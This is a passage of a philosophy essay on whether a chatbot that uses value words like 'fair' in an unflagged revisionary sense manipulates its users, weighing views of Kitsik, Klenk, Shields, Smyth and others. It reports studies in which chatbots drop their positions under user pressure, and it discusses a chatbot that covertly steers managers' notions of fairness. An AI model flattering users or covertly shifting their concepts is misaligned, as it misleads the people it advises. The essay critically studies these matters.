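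This last condition needs a test, because people sometimes take offence unreasonably, for instance when someone politely challenges their politics with good arguments. Kitsik thinks it is reasonable to object if others exercised significant control over how you form beliefs when they could, in principle, have persuaded, informed or taught you openly, even if that would have been slower, more expensive or somewhat less effective. In one of her examples, a doctor who favours an operation tells the patient that the chance of survival is 99%, knowing that patients agree less readily when they hear of a 1% chance of dying. The doctor could instead have recommended the operation and explained why.

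Levy would say that the doctor has in effect recommended the operation, and that a doctor's recommendation is a good reason to have it. Kitsik replies that even if Levy is right, the patient can object that the doctor gave this reason in a way that left the patient less control than an explicit recommendation would have. This objection is about control, not about whether the doctor bypassed the patient's reasoning, so arguing that nudges give reasons doesn't answer it.

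A speaker can respect the hearer's control by openly proposing a revision and explaining what it is meant to achieve and how. Kitsik observes that philosophers who publish a case for redefining a word usually do this. Others have recommended talking as if the word already had the desired meaning, or winning over a few prominent speakers whom the rest will copy. With either approach, most of the people affected would never hear the arguments for the change.

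Kitsik concludes only that there is a reason against such methods, which stronger reasons may outweigh. For example, judges sometimes withhold a defendant's past crimes from jurors, who tend to give them too much weight. The jurors could reasonably resent this, but the practice may still be right because of what is at stake for others. Kitsik thinks social pressure against sports fans who describe a heavy defeat as "rape" is plausibly justified, since the metaphor encourages false ideas that do serious harm, and argument alone is unlikely to change many minds. She is less convinced by an imagined campaign to redefine "man" and "woman" to keep gender inequality constantly in view, because people can reasonably disagree about what deserves their attention. A defender of either campaign may say that if nobody well-meaning shapes people's concepts, they will inevitably be shaped by chance or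 ill will. Kitsik answers that campaigners could also teach people how words affect their thinking and let them choose for themselves.

Suppose, then, that the company sincerely believes managers undervalue workers who would be hard to replace. It tells the chatbot to call the replacement-cost split fair so that managers will gradually come to think about pay in this way. This meets all of Kitsik's conditions, and the company has a weaker excuse than most campaigners for not giving its reasons. Campaigners can say that their arguments would never reach a whole population, but the company's chatbot is already talking to each manager and could give the reasons in one more sentence.

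Kitsik's argument doesn't cover every version of the case. If nobody planned the change, nobody deliberately shaped the manager's beliefs. If the company only wanted fewer questions, it wasn't being paternalistic, although it would be strange to say that the manager then had less to complain about. Kitsik sets selfish engineering aside because it is more obviously wrong. She is also mainly concerned with lasting changes in people's automatic associations, and a single answer about a bonus is unlikely to cause one. Her argument applies most strongly to a chatbot that repeatedly gives the same managers the same kind of answer.

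### The argument in steps

By combining these complaints, a critic can build an argument that depends on neither a secret plan nor a lasting change in anyone's concepts:

1. Someone who hears a value term without any comment on its sense is entitled to assume that it has one of the senses she would ordinarily expect.
2. A speaker who uses the term in a revisionary sense without saying so gains her approval for something through that assumption.
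3. She has no sign of the change, so she cannot weigh it.
4. The speaker could have told her the new sense, and the reasons for it, at little cost.
5. It is manipulative to gain someone's approval by a means she cannot weigh when one could have told her openly.
6. So the unflagged use of a value term in a revisionary sense is manipulative, and it is wrong unless something more important justifies it.

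Premise 1 can be defended against Ludlow's view that speakers work out the meanings of their words as they talk. If he is right, nobody is entitled to a fixed sense, but under premise 1 she is entitled only to a sense that she would expect. Ludlow himself also says that people who borrow a sense from another group should signal it.

Rudolph would reject premise 3 for most conversations, because she thinks hearers usually realise, at least implicitly, that a word is up for discussion. The oat milk case supports her. The critic can concede this and restrict the conclusion to changes that hearers don't notice. Experiments would be needed to find out how many such changes there are.

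Someone persuaded by Gallie's work on contested concepts may deny premise 4, arguing that any explanation of "fair" will contain another disputed word. But the chatbot only needed to mention replacement cost.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 5. Levy would say that a hearer who follows an implicit recommendation is responding to a reason, and so has weighed something. Kitsik's reply about control answers this, though it may not be needed here, since Levy agrees that misleading frames subvert autonomy as lies do. Susser and colleagues would insist that a manipulator must intend the influence. Without that requirement, the premise counts people as manipulators even if they had no idea what they were doing, which is not how most people use the word. With it, the argument shows that concealed use is manipulative, but shows only that other unflagged uses mislead the hearer and give her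 a legitimate complaint.

### A definition kept in reserve

A speaker who uses a familiar word in a private sense also has an advantage when challenged. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call the practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". The speaker uses a word with a narrow technical definition, benefits from its richer everyday associations, and retreats to the definition if anyone objects that the claim is exaggerated.

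Their examples come from the way researchers and companies talk about AI. To the public, "aligned" suggests that an AI system is in moral harmony with human values. In technical work, alignment usually means something much narrower, such as training a system to score well on a model of people's preferences. A developer can therefore seem to offer an ethical assurance while committing only to the technique. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in the 1970s. He criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", and suggested that they try a meaningless label like "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something.

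LaCroix and colleagues hold people responsible for a foreseeable misunderstanding if a less misleading word was available, even if they didn't intend to deceive. They regard carrying on anyway as wilful disregard, and they don't think scare quotes or a footnote with the technical definition excuse the speaker. They say the practice also exists outside AI. For instance, an official who denied that waterboarding was torture could retreat to the 2002 memo if anyone protested.

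Their criticism applies when a chatbot talks about itself. If a user asks it whether she can trust it and it replies that it is "aligned", she hears the moral sense of the word, and the company can defend the reply using the technical sense. The criticism also applies to "fair" if the company has a document somewhere that defines a fair bonus by replacement cost. The manager takes the word as ordinary praise for the split, and the company can produce the document if the second worker complains.

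Glosslighting fits less well when the chatbot merely absorbed its sense of "fair" from other people's writing. It normally involves an audience in which experts know the narrow definition and the public doesn't, but here nobody has a definition in mind beforehand. Still, a chatbot can usually supply one when asked. This helps managers who ask, because they learn what the figures depend on, but it does nothing for the rest, and in any later dispute the company can say that its chatbot always explains itself on request.

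Using two senses at once isn't objectionable in itself. A blog post, Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse*, recalls a sign for a university origami society's meeting, which prompted someone to remark that he thought they had folded years ago. The writer, who co-wrote a 2001 paper on double meanings that LaCroix and colleagues cite, argues that such ambiguity brings people together when they are on roughly equal terms but can become manipulation when one side has more power. The difference in power may matter less than the fact that everyone who laughed at the pun understood both senses. As the chatbot's customer, the manager could stop using it tomorrow, but she understands only one of the senses.

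### Choosing among ordinary senses

The critic's argument must not count innocent speech as manipulative. An unexplained equal split is an easy case, because the figures show which ordinary sense of "fair" the chatbot chose. The case is harder if the manager uses the hours to calculate a payment of $5,000 for the first worker and asks whether it would be fair, and the chatbot simply answers no because it has equal shares in mind. She can't tell from the answer which sense the chatbot is using, and may suspect that she has the hours wrong.

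The argument doesn't imply that this answer is manipulative, since under premise 1 she is entitled only to one of the senses she would expect, and she got one. The answer is unhelpful, and a good adviser would have said more. But if it were manipulative, almost any brief answer to a question about fairness would be too. If, however, the company chose equal shares for its own purposes and told the chatbot not to mention them, that would be intentional and covert, so it could count as manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account even though the sense is ordinary.

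Kazankov and Yi, by contrast, call a use a misuse only if the word's meaning is settled enough to decide the matter, which normally requires that experts agree and that ordinary speakers defer to them. They hesitate over "art" and "love" because it is unclear whether people ever deferred to experts on those words. The same seems true of "fair". A critic of the chatbot therefore does better to rely on what the manager expected than to claim that the chatbot broke a rule of English.

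### Honest misuse

In the cases that Kazankov and Yi call linguistic imposters, the speaker is as mistaken as the hearer. People systematically misuse a word and believe they are using it correctly, at least partly because they misunderstand what it means. "Grooming", for instance, means building a relationship with a child in order to abuse the child, but some Americans came to apply it to school lessons that mention sexual orientation or gender identity. In an April 2022 survey, 45% of likely Republican voters agreed that teachers and parents who support such discussions are "groomers". Kazankov and Yi don't count someone who knows what "grooming" means but falsely believes that the teachers intend abuse, because that person is wrong about the teachers, not the word. Nor do they count Rufo's own use of "critical race theory", because he knew what the term meant and spread a misunderstanding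 that he didn't share.

A parent gets the same false impression whether she hears the word from a campaigner or from someone the campaigner has misled into misusing it. Yet it would be odd to call the misled speaker manipulative. Kazankov and Yi leave open how much responsibility such speakers bear. A chatbot that learned "fair" from pay consultants' documents is in much the same position as the misled speaker, so the critic's charge of manipulation applies better to the consultants, if they knew what they were doing.

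Repeating a misuse of a word can do damage even when the speaker is honest. Kazankov and Yi argue that as a misuse becomes routine, people stop wondering whether the word applies, and conclusions that once took some effort start to feel obvious. People who need the word in its old sense may then lose it. A survivor of grooming complained that the new use took away the real meaning of words that survivors need to describe what happened to them. Similarly, if enough managers get used to hearing replacement-cost splits called fair, the second worker may say that his bonus is unfair and his manager may think he has misunderstood the word.

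## The view that marking a new sense makes it legitimate

The case against unflagged revision depends on the hearer having no sign that a word's meaning has changed. Marking the new sense gives her that sign, so someone could accept all the objections to unflagged use and still hold that marking answers them. How well it answers them depends on how much she can learn from the marking.

### Proposing a use of a word

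The most open way to press for a new use of a word is to make what Hansen calls a metalinguistic proposal. The speaker expresses the belief that using a word in a certain way is a good idea and in the hearer's interest. She intends the hearer to treat that belief, and any further reasons she gives, as a reason to use the word that way, and she intends him to do so. In one of Hansen's examples, an expert from the RAND Corporation recommended in the early 1980s that people say "keyboarding" instead of "typing". The expert explained that "typing" sounded like a low-status secretarial skill, and that managers would be more willing to learn it under a name that suggested computers.

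Any speaker of a language may propose a use of a word, though Hansen adds that nobody is entitled to have a proposal accepted. Requiring a use takes special authority. A journal editor can require authors to write "they" instead of "he" as a condition of publication, and the Academy of the Hebrew Language sets usage that binds government agencies in Israel. The manager's employer could require her to call a split by hours the fair one, but the chatbot has no such power over her and can only propose a use.

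A speaker can propose a use properly and still fail, because hearers have to adopt it. For example, in a large collection of American English from 2015 to 2017, "typing" occurs 2,136 times and "keyboarding" seven times. Proposals succeed more often within a single conversation. Hansen describes an experiment by the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark in which two people, separated by a barrier, had to put matching sets of picture cards in the same order. When one person called a shoe "a docksider", the other asked whether that was a kind of dog, and they settled on "pennyloafer" and kept using it. Another pair disagreed over whether to call a picture "red dog" or "red lab", and neither gave way until the eighth and last round. Both knew throughout which picture they meant, and neither had done anything wrong.

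### What the manager can do with a marked answer

If the chatbot had explained its sense of "fair", the manager could have rejected it, perhaps because she disagreed or would have been embarrassed to explain it to the workers, and asked for a split by hours instead. Or she could have kept the figures without treating "fair" as praise. She would then have known that the first worker would cost the most to replace, which would be useful if she feared losing him, without concluding that he deserved $6,000.

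Discounting is probably the hardest of these. A familiar word can arouse approval even in someone who has just read its definition, and only experiments can show how often this happens. Refusing is also possible only if the hearer is in a position to refuse, so Matthew Shields's worry about domination applies here. But a manager who doesn't know that the chatbot has chosen a sense can't do any of these things.

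### Four ways of marking the bonus reply

The chatbot could mark its answer more or less fully.

| Marking | The chatbot's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Scare quotes | The "fair" split is $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000. |
| Gloss | By "fair" I mean here in proportion to what it would cost to replace each worker. That gives $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000. |
| Contrast | It depends on what you count as fair. Going by hours gives $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000, and an equal split gives $3,000 each. Going by the cost of replacing each worker gives $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000. |
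| Open proposal | Most people would split this by hours ($5,000, $3,000 and $1,000) or equally ($3,000 each). I suggest treating replacement cost as the fair basis, because the first worker would be hardest to replace. That gives $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000, so the second worker gets $1,000 less than on either usual basis. If that seems wrong to you, use one of the others. |

The manager can see from the scare quotes that "fair" is being used oddly, but not how. The speakers Ludlow describes use air quotes to borrow a sense from another group, which works when the hearer knows the group. The manager doesn't, and may take the scare quotes for sarcasm. The quotes also let the company disown the usage. Hansen points out that a speaker can leave it unclear whether she is making a proposal or just being provocative, see whether she gets away with it, and claim to have been joking if she doesn't.

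The gloss gives the sense. Companies also write such glosses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, explains that "good values" means "genuine care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom" to apply them, not a fixed list of correct values. Replacement cost is easier to define precisely than care or wisdom, but the manager still can't see how the chatbot arrived at $12,000, $4,000 and $2,000, or whether those figures include training. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, make the general point that a definition settles which of several meanings a speaker intends but leaves the borderline cases open.

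The gloss also leaves out that the usual senses would give other sums, and it may persuade her as well as inform her. Hansen reports an experiment he ran with Emmanuel Chemla on a story by the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which someone runs over a child's go-cart. Austin thought it obvious that the driver did this deliberately but not intentionally. The researchers could easily sway participants towards either word by how they explained the case, and without an explanation participants showed no preference.

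The contrast lets the manager see, without doing the arithmetic, that the second worker loses $1,000 under replacement cost. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend something close to this, showing rival readings side by side with brief reasons, as a remedy for "ambiguity collapse." This happens when a language model is given a word with several legitimate readings and adopts one without saying so. In their example, a hiring manager asks which applicant is the most qualified and gets a name, as if there were a fact of the matter. They call part of the harm "normative smuggling," in which the model's criteria replace the user's reasons while the result is made to look neutral.

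Someone still has to choose which senses to list. The chatbot leaves out need, seniority and the quality of each person's work without explaining why. It also lists replacement cost beside two ordinary senses as though all three were equally common, which makes an unusual sense look more established than it is.

In the open proposal, the speaker corrects that, gives a reason and says who loses. The proposal can still hide an unstated reason. On Hansen's account, the speaker presents the new use as in the hearer's interest. If the company actually wants managers to ask fewer questions, the proposal is insincere, though it reads the same. The manager can at least judge the stated reason, which may be a good one whatever the company's motive.

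### Deliberating with the people affected

An open proposal in a private chat asks one person to decide about a word that other people also use. In later work, Kitsik recommends what she calls participatory conceptual engineering, in which people openly discuss how to improve their shared language, mainly to govern their own concepts. She had earlier defended people's authority over their own beliefs, and she now adds that governing those beliefs well is part of a good life and something people owe to their communities. Marking a new sense respects that authority, but it does less to help people govern their beliefs well if they merely accept or decline the definitions a chatbot offers.

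Kitsik doesn't think people can manage this by adopting private definitions, because an old concept tends to keep influencing their thinking after they have decided to replace it. Taking part need not be demanding. If friends in a pub insist that only a boss can commit sexual harassment, and only at work, one can ask why they use the term so narrowly and discuss the answer.

The manager could likewise put the chatbot's proposal to the three workers. The second worker could then reply to the argument for paying him $1,000 less, and he may have information that the chatbot lacks, such as how much of the first worker's job he has been doing. Kitsik thinks that ordinary speakers often have such relevant knowledge, and that giving them a say may be worth it even where it lowers the quality of the discussion. She concedes that one person can do little to change a language and asks only for reasonable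 efforts. A chatbot can suggest such a conversation but can't replace it, because a thousand managers who each accept its proposal in private have not deliberated with one another.

### Repair

Chatbots could also reveal a mismatch of meaning as a conversation goes on. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use. A user and a chatbot may both say "fairness" but apply it by different criteria. Vishwarupe et al. want chatbots to present a contested view as one among several (scoping), to point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence (signalling), and to change position only for a stated reason (repair). The user can then see what the chatbot has been counting as relevant, and so where its use of the word differs from hers.

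One study tested how chatbots behave when a user insists on a view without offering any new argument. Each reply gets 1 or 0 for scoping and the same for signalling. For repair, it gets 1 if the chatbot changes its position for a good reason or holds firm with a justification, 0 if it simply gives in, and a value in between for mixed cases. The overall score is the product of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0. Over 198 short conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73% of the time and averaged 0.21. GPT-4o averaged 0.14 on 100 of the conversations. Both did worst on personal and professional questions.

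The team wrote its own prompts, which tested pressure over opinions, not confusion over words, and the developers have since released newer models. The finding still bears on marking, because an invitation to refuse is less useful if the chatbot abandons its view as soon as the manager objects. If she replies that hours are the only fair basis, the chatbot should give her the split by hours, since the decision is hers, but it should not pretend that she has answered its point about how hard the first worker would be to replace.

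### When a sense needs marking

A chatbot cannot mark every word, so it needs some way to choose which to mark. A plausible rule is to mark a sense whenever another ordinary sense of the word would change the answer. In its published specification, OpenAI (2025) similarly instructs its assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

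The rule handles simple cases well. If two workers put in the same hours and would cost the same to replace, each of them gets half under every sense of "fair" being considered, and the chatbot needn't explain which it means. With the $9,000 bonus, the senses lead to different sums, so it must. A joke may hurt someone's feelings without damaging their reputation, so a chatbot asked whether the joke did harm should say which kind it means. Similarly, whether waterboarding counts as torture depends on whether one uses the United Nations definition or the 2002 memo's.

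The rule is too strict in one respect, because it would require the chatbot to mark the sense in the case of an equal split, even though the figures already make it plain. There should be an exception for such cases, and presumably for those where the difference is a few dollars.

The rule can also require too little. Suppose the manager has already ruled out equal shares and asks whether $1,000 is fair for the third worker. Hours and replacement cost both give $1,000, so the rule lets the chatbot say yes without explaining that it used replacement cost. She will probably take this as support for going by hours, and be surprised when the chatbot tells her that $3,000 is too much for the second worker. A better rule would take account of how the user is likely to use the answer.

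Any version of this view depends on the chatbot recognising the ordinary senses of a word. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models divide things up. In a case where only one division gave everyone an equal payoff, people chose that division more often than any other, in 32.6% of responses. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. About two-thirds of the human responses favoured other divisions, so equality is not the only ordinary sense of "fair". But a model that almost never chooses an equal split may also fail to compare its own answer with one.

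A chatbot that breaks this rule hasn't necessarily manipulated anyone. The rule covers choices between two ordinary senses, and the critic's argument doesn't apply to those. It is better understood as a standard for good advice.

### Length, tone and vagueness that people need

The obvious objection to marking is that it makes replies longer. In the bonus case, the open proposal takes about sixty words and the unexplained answer takes eight. The extra length is worthwhile when $9,000 is at stake, but in a long report full of value terms it could make it hard for readers to find what they wanted to know.

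*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea much further than a contrast. For an open question such as "Should we fear death?", its system lays out the decisions that lead to different answers, and the user can change a decision and see what follows. The system produced an average of 60 decisions and 140 answers per philosophical question. Fifteen students tried it, five of them on philosophy. These five each wrote an essay after talking to ChatGPT, then revised it after using the system. All five made changes, and one reversed their answer. One found the system "overwhelming" but also a source of ideas, and another worried about "losing the plot" but found it very helpful in the end. They always used the system second, so some of the changes may reflect more time to think.

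Leaving every choice to the user isn't a solution either. *Designing for Disagreement* (2026) considers robots that must decide whom to help first. It argues that applying a single rule without telling users hides a value judgment, while letting users configure everything burdens people who are short of time. It recommends limited options that people can contest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often pick one reading to be useful, and suggest a control that switches between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". But the manager would have no reason to use it unless she already suspected there were alternatives, so a sense as unusual as replacement cost needs at least a gloss by default.

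Marking can also sound condescending. A pay consultant doesn't need to hear that replacement cost is an unusual basis for fairness, and it may not be unusual to her. The chatbot can avoid some of this by saying what it did ("I went by replacement cost") instead of giving a lesson on the word. It also needn't mark the sense every time. Hansen reports that people who have settled on a term with a partner tend to keep using it, and are slower to understand the partner if he suddenly switches terms. By that reasoning, a chatbot should mark a sense when it first uses it and again if the sense changes.

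Vishwarupe and colleagues see a risk that models trained to mark their views will learn to add "some say X, others say Y" whether or not a real alternative exists. They also fear that marking could become a way to shift responsibility onto users, as it would if an assistant told the manager that fairness is subjective. She could act on being told that the second worker would get $3,000 on either usual basis.

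Sometimes people are better off leaving a word vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that "we are the 99%" united people with quite different grievances because it was so unspecific, and that diplomats draft open clauses so that states with opposed interests can sign. A chatbot that insisted on defining every such phrase could break up agreements that depend on nobody asking what the phrase means. The benefits of vagueness are no excuse in the manager's case, since someone has to pay out definite sums. They are a better reason for leaving "fair" undefined in a company's statement of principles, at least until the company has to divide a bonus.

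### Whether to use a new word

The chatbot could avoid the difficulty by dropping "fair" and calling its answer "the replacement-weighted split". Many philosophers who want to change how people think would rather keep the familiar word. *How words matter* (Koch 2023) gives a psychological reason to keep it.

People tend to assume that an unfamiliar word applies to something they don't yet have a word for. In one experiment, children as young as 22 months saw a doll, a dog and an unfamiliar object, and when an adult asked for the "zoob" they tended to choose the unfamiliar object. In another, all the university students did the same with invented words. People also tend to assume that a noun names a real kind of thing, whose members have a lot in common. Children thought a trait would last longer when experimenters used a noun for the person, such as "carrot-eater".

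Koch applies this to a proposal by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who want "belief" to cover information that someone keeps in a notebook and can reliably look up. Koch assumes that the word now covers only what is in a person's head. If Clark and Chalmers introduced "alliefs" for the wider category, people would tend to think alliefs were something other than beliefs, although every belief would be an allief. If they introduced "exliefs" for the notebook cases alone, people would take beliefs and exliefs for two separate natural kinds. Extending "belief" to the notebook cases avoids both mistakes.

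This gives a reason to keep the old word when the new category has no name yet, when it overlaps considerably with the old one, and when people would do better to treat it as the more unified and informative of the two. Replacement cost fits this argument badly. "Fair" is an adjective, so the tendency about nouns doesn't apply. In the manager's case, the new sense and the usual ones give different splits, and Koch says that when the overlap is small, the tendency to keep words apart favours a new word. A defender of the chatbot's usage would also have to show that replacement cost is the more unified idea of fairness.

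Koch accepts that once someone explains how two words are related, people stop assuming that the words must apply to different things. He thinks reformers can rarely give a whole population this explanation, so most successful changes work through conventions and social norms that people are barely aware of. A chatbot doesn't face this difficulty, so much of the reason for keeping the old word disappears. Koch's argument is strongest where changes spread without explanation, which is the situation that troubles Kitsik.

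If the chatbot only wants to report what a split by replacement cost would look like, a new phrase is better because it gives the manager the figures without praising the split. But she asked what would be fair, and if the chatbot has a reason to think that replacement cost matters to fairness, using the new phrase avoids her question. Plunkett and Sundell's speakers refused to swap "athlete" for "competitor of any species" for much the same reason. If the chatbot instead openly proposes using "fair" for this split, it can argue the point, but it also praises the split while still trying to justify it.

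## The view that marking is not enough

Suppose the chatbot sends the manager the open proposal, the fullest of the marked replies. Several philosophers give reasons to think this use of "fair" could still be illegitimate. The speaker may not care whether the manager sees a good reason for it, or may be protecting an interest instead of trying to get the word right. The speaker may also have no standing to change a word that everyone shares, or the new sense may be a bad one.

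### Manipulation in plain view

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so on their account a fully marked sense can hardly be manipulative. Klenk rejects that definition and offers five cases against it, three of which he takes from other philosophers. In one, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there on holiday. She can see what he is doing, and she cancels the trip. In another, an employee is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the promotion.

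The other three cases involve propaganda or the internet. Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who deserted. The Black soldiers didn't believe the promise, and the propagandists knew this. But white soldiers couldn't be sure that the Black soldiers didn't believe it, and their distrust led the Americans to withdraw Black units. A woman who works in online marketing knows she is being targeted with baby advertisements as she nears thirty, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. A moderate Republican knows that radicals on Twitter want to make her angry, but gets angry anyway.

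Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on these cases. If manipulation must be hidden, a buyer who sees through a car salesman's flattery has not been manipulated, however hard the salesman tried. Whether the salesman manipulated the buyer then depends on how alert or lucky the buyer was. Klenk thinks this wrongly shifts responsibility to the buyer and encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating the manipulators.

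Klenk defines manipulation solely by the attitude of the person exerting the influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk calls this careless influence, and it can occur even when the influencer knows that she has good reasons. To detect it, Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. A meditation app's reminders, for example, aren't manipulative if the developer sends them because they show users a reason to meditate, but they are if the developer would send them anyway to keep people using the app.

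A company could fail this test with an open proposal. Suppose it writes twenty versions of the chatbot's argument for replacement cost and keeps whichever persuades the most managers. The winning version may contain a good reason, such as the difficulty of replacing the first worker, but the company would have kept it even if the reason had been weak. On Klenk's definition this is manipulative, even though the managers read the whole argument.

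Someone who thinks marking is enough can accept this and ask what is wrong with it. Klenk doesn't use "manipulation" as a term of condemnation. He admits his definition covers much ordinary selling, and he suspects careless influence is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with young children. So his account needs a further premise before it counts against the company. A plausible one is that the manager asked for advice, and an adviser should care whether she sees the reasons for it.

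*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) compares conceptions of manipulation to searchlights, because each leads designers to look at different things. A company that thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will check whether its chatbot explains the senses in which it uses words, and may check nothing else. "Manipulation" is a value term too, and the company has an interest in which sense its testers adopt.

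### Speakers who are not trying to get the word right

Philosophers usually assume that people who argue about a word want to find the best way to use it. Shields (2021), in *Conceptual Domination*, calls this the Inquiry Assumption and thinks it lies behind talk of "negotiating" and "proposing" meanings. He imagines a scholar who concludes, after honest thought, that spending money is a form of speech, and a lobbyist who drafts a law with the same definition because his clients will profit from it. Only the scholar would give up the definition on learning that it was mistaken.

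Shields calls what the lobbyist does conceptual domination. Speakers do this when they use institutions and institutional authority to get a view of a concept widely adopted and enforced, because the view serves interests that are irrelevant or hostile to inquiry. These interests are usually material, but they needn't be.

Shields applies this to the 2002 memo that defined torture narrowly. In 2009 the law professor David Luban told Congress that the memo left out the most relevant precedent, *United States v. Lee*, in which a court upheld the convictions of law officers who had waterboarded prisoners to extract confessions. Luban said any lawyer could find the case in seconds by searching for "water torture". He didn't believe that such able lawyers could have written the memos in good faith. Jay Bybee, who signed the memo, said its conclusions were his office's honest advice. Shields answers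 that even a sincere statement of this kind wouldn't settle the matter, since people are often wrong about their own motives.

Nobody can observe motives directly, so Shields looks for signs of them. The reasoning may be strikingly poor, as Luban thought it was in the memo. Speakers may use their official position to close the question, and may avoid defending their view to others who know the subject. The people who wrote the memo did both, because they settled the definition in secret within the executive branch. Speakers may also fail to disclose what they stand to gain. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a person can reason badly in good faith.

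A defender of marking could say that the memo did harm because it was secret. Shields's other main example is harder to answer because the definition was public. In multi-level marketing, people pay to join a company's sales network and earn money by selling its products and recruiting others. If only members buy the products, they can recover their costs only by recruiting more members, so most of them must lose money. American courts have therefore treated the absence of outside customers as a sign of a pyramid scheme.

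A 2017 bill in the US Congress proposed to outlaw pyramid schemes, which it defined as plans that pay people for recruiting rather than mainly for sales to "ultimate users". It defined an ultimate user as anyone who uses the product, "whether or not the individual is a participant", so a company with no outside customers could escape the label. Shields reports that industry lobbyists helped draft the bill. Two people who wrote articles defending it had financial links to the industry, one through political donations and the other through paid research, and neither mentioned this in her article. Although the bill stated its definition of "pyramid scheme" openly, readers could not see who benefited from it.

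The manager is in a similar position if the chatbot explains replacement cost without telling her that the company wants fewer questions. Inviting her to refuse doesn't remove the problem. Shields describes an employer who holds regular meetings, listens thoughtfully to the staff and ignores everything they suggest. A company could likewise invite every manager to reject its sense of "fair" and keep using it no matter how many did. A single reply wouldn't reveal this, and Shields says detecting domination usually means watching speakers over time and in different settings.

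His charge fits some chatbots better than others. A manager who can ignore the advice or buy another product is hardly under the company's authority. The charge is more serious if her employer makes the chatbot's "fair" split binding, because the workers have no say. Shields also allows that conceptual domination is sometimes justified. For example, legislators facing a public health emergency may have to fix a definition while experts still disagree about it.

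### Who may settle a shared word

A sincere speaker with good arguments may still lack the standing to decide what a shared word means. Queloz and Bieber (2021) argue in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* that the difficulty of getting people to adopt improved concepts protects them, though reformers often regret it. A society could make such reforms easy by giving some body the power to enforce them, but it would then have to worry about who might use that power next.

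Queloz and Bieber give two reasons for keeping reform difficult. One comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that the memory of past cruelty should make people wary of concentrated power. On this view, even a reformer who would use the power well shouldn't have it, because somebody else may inherit it. The other is that democracy requires the consent of the governed, and anyone who controls what people mean by "legitimate" can produce that consent without earning it. They say that powerful private organisations can pose the same danger as governments.

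They accept central control where people need to coordinate. The World Health Organization, for instance, publishes and revises a classification of diseases so that doctors, insurers and regulators mean the same thing by a diagnosis. But they want such control to be limited to a particular domain, openly declared, and exercised by people who are accountable to others, for example through elections.

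Marking meets only the condition of openness. A general chatbot may use "fair" in advice about bonuses, divorces and taxes, a far wider domain than disease. Managers can't vote out the directors of the company that provides the chatbot, though they can switch to another provider. The second worker can't even do that, because he isn't a customer.

The argument is weaker against a single conversation. Queloz and Bieber mainly oppose the power to enforce a concept and want reformers to have to persuade people. A chatbot that makes an open proposal to one manager is trying to persuade. The danger increases as one company's chatbots take part in more of the conversations in which people learn to use the word. Queloz and Bieber also concede that nobody acquires concepts free of other people's power, since schools teach geometry to children who have to attend. But they object to similar methods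 in politics, where people are entitled to understand words such as "justice" and "equality" differently, and "fair" surely belongs with those words.

Smyth, in *The New Philosopher-Kings*, is concerned more with whether a particular change is justified to the people whose word it is than with how much power the reformer has. He argues that good effects aren't enough to justify a new concept. People have a right to have their concepts changed only by someone with the authority to do so, and the right is stronger when they have built their identity around the concept, as many have with "gay". They hold this right against the community, or against anyone powerful enough to bring about the change, so one person who uses a word oddly doesn't violate it.

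In Smyth's view, a reformer has authority only if they can tell a truthful story that connects both the aim and the method to strong reasons that the people affected already have. These must be reasons that most of those people would recognise if they were reflective and well informed, even if they don't actually agree. Smyth thinks that extending "marriage" to same-sex couples passes this test, because much of the opposition came from disgust or from the false belief that homosexuality is a choice.

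Smyth thinks an early proposal by the philosopher Sally Haslanger fails this test. She suggested using racial terms for groups that society subordinates or privileges because of features it associates with their ancestry. But many Black people also value blackness for its joy, pride and shared culture, and Smyth sees no bias in their reluctance to give that up. He notes that Haslanger has since said she mainly wanted to provoke discussion.

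By this standard, a company that wanted people to count replacement cost towards fairness would have to show that most of those who give and receive bonuses have strong reasons to do so. The first worker has an obvious reason, since he gets more money, but the company would also need to find one for the second. Marking lets the company explain why people should count replacement cost, but the explanation must also be true.

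The difficulty is deciding whose objections to discount. The company could say that the second worker is biased because he would lose $1,000, and Smyth admits that it is hard to say how far a test like his should depart from people's actual opinions. Crisp, in *Towards an ethics of conceptual engineering*, treats reaching agreement as a key aim, which at least gives the second worker's opinion some weight. *Conceptual economics* may cast doubt on the whole picture, since it argues that people create, contest and police concepts together, and that nobody can stand outside this activity and redesign it. If so, the company is one participant among many, and the question is whether it has too much influence over the others.

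### Revisions that corrupt a word

Marking a new sense doesn't settle whether it is a good one. In *Amelioration vs Perversion*, Marques (2020) argues that some revisions are illegitimate even when the people making them mean well. She calls these revisions meaning perversions and defines them in two ways.

She defines a meaning perversion causally as an attempt to hijack language, such as that of justice, politics or virtue, in a way that makes people worse off. She also gives a constitutive definition, on which a speaker perverts a word's meaning if he presents his use of it as applying the values the word takes for granted, but erodes those values by applying it to something that doesn't fit them.

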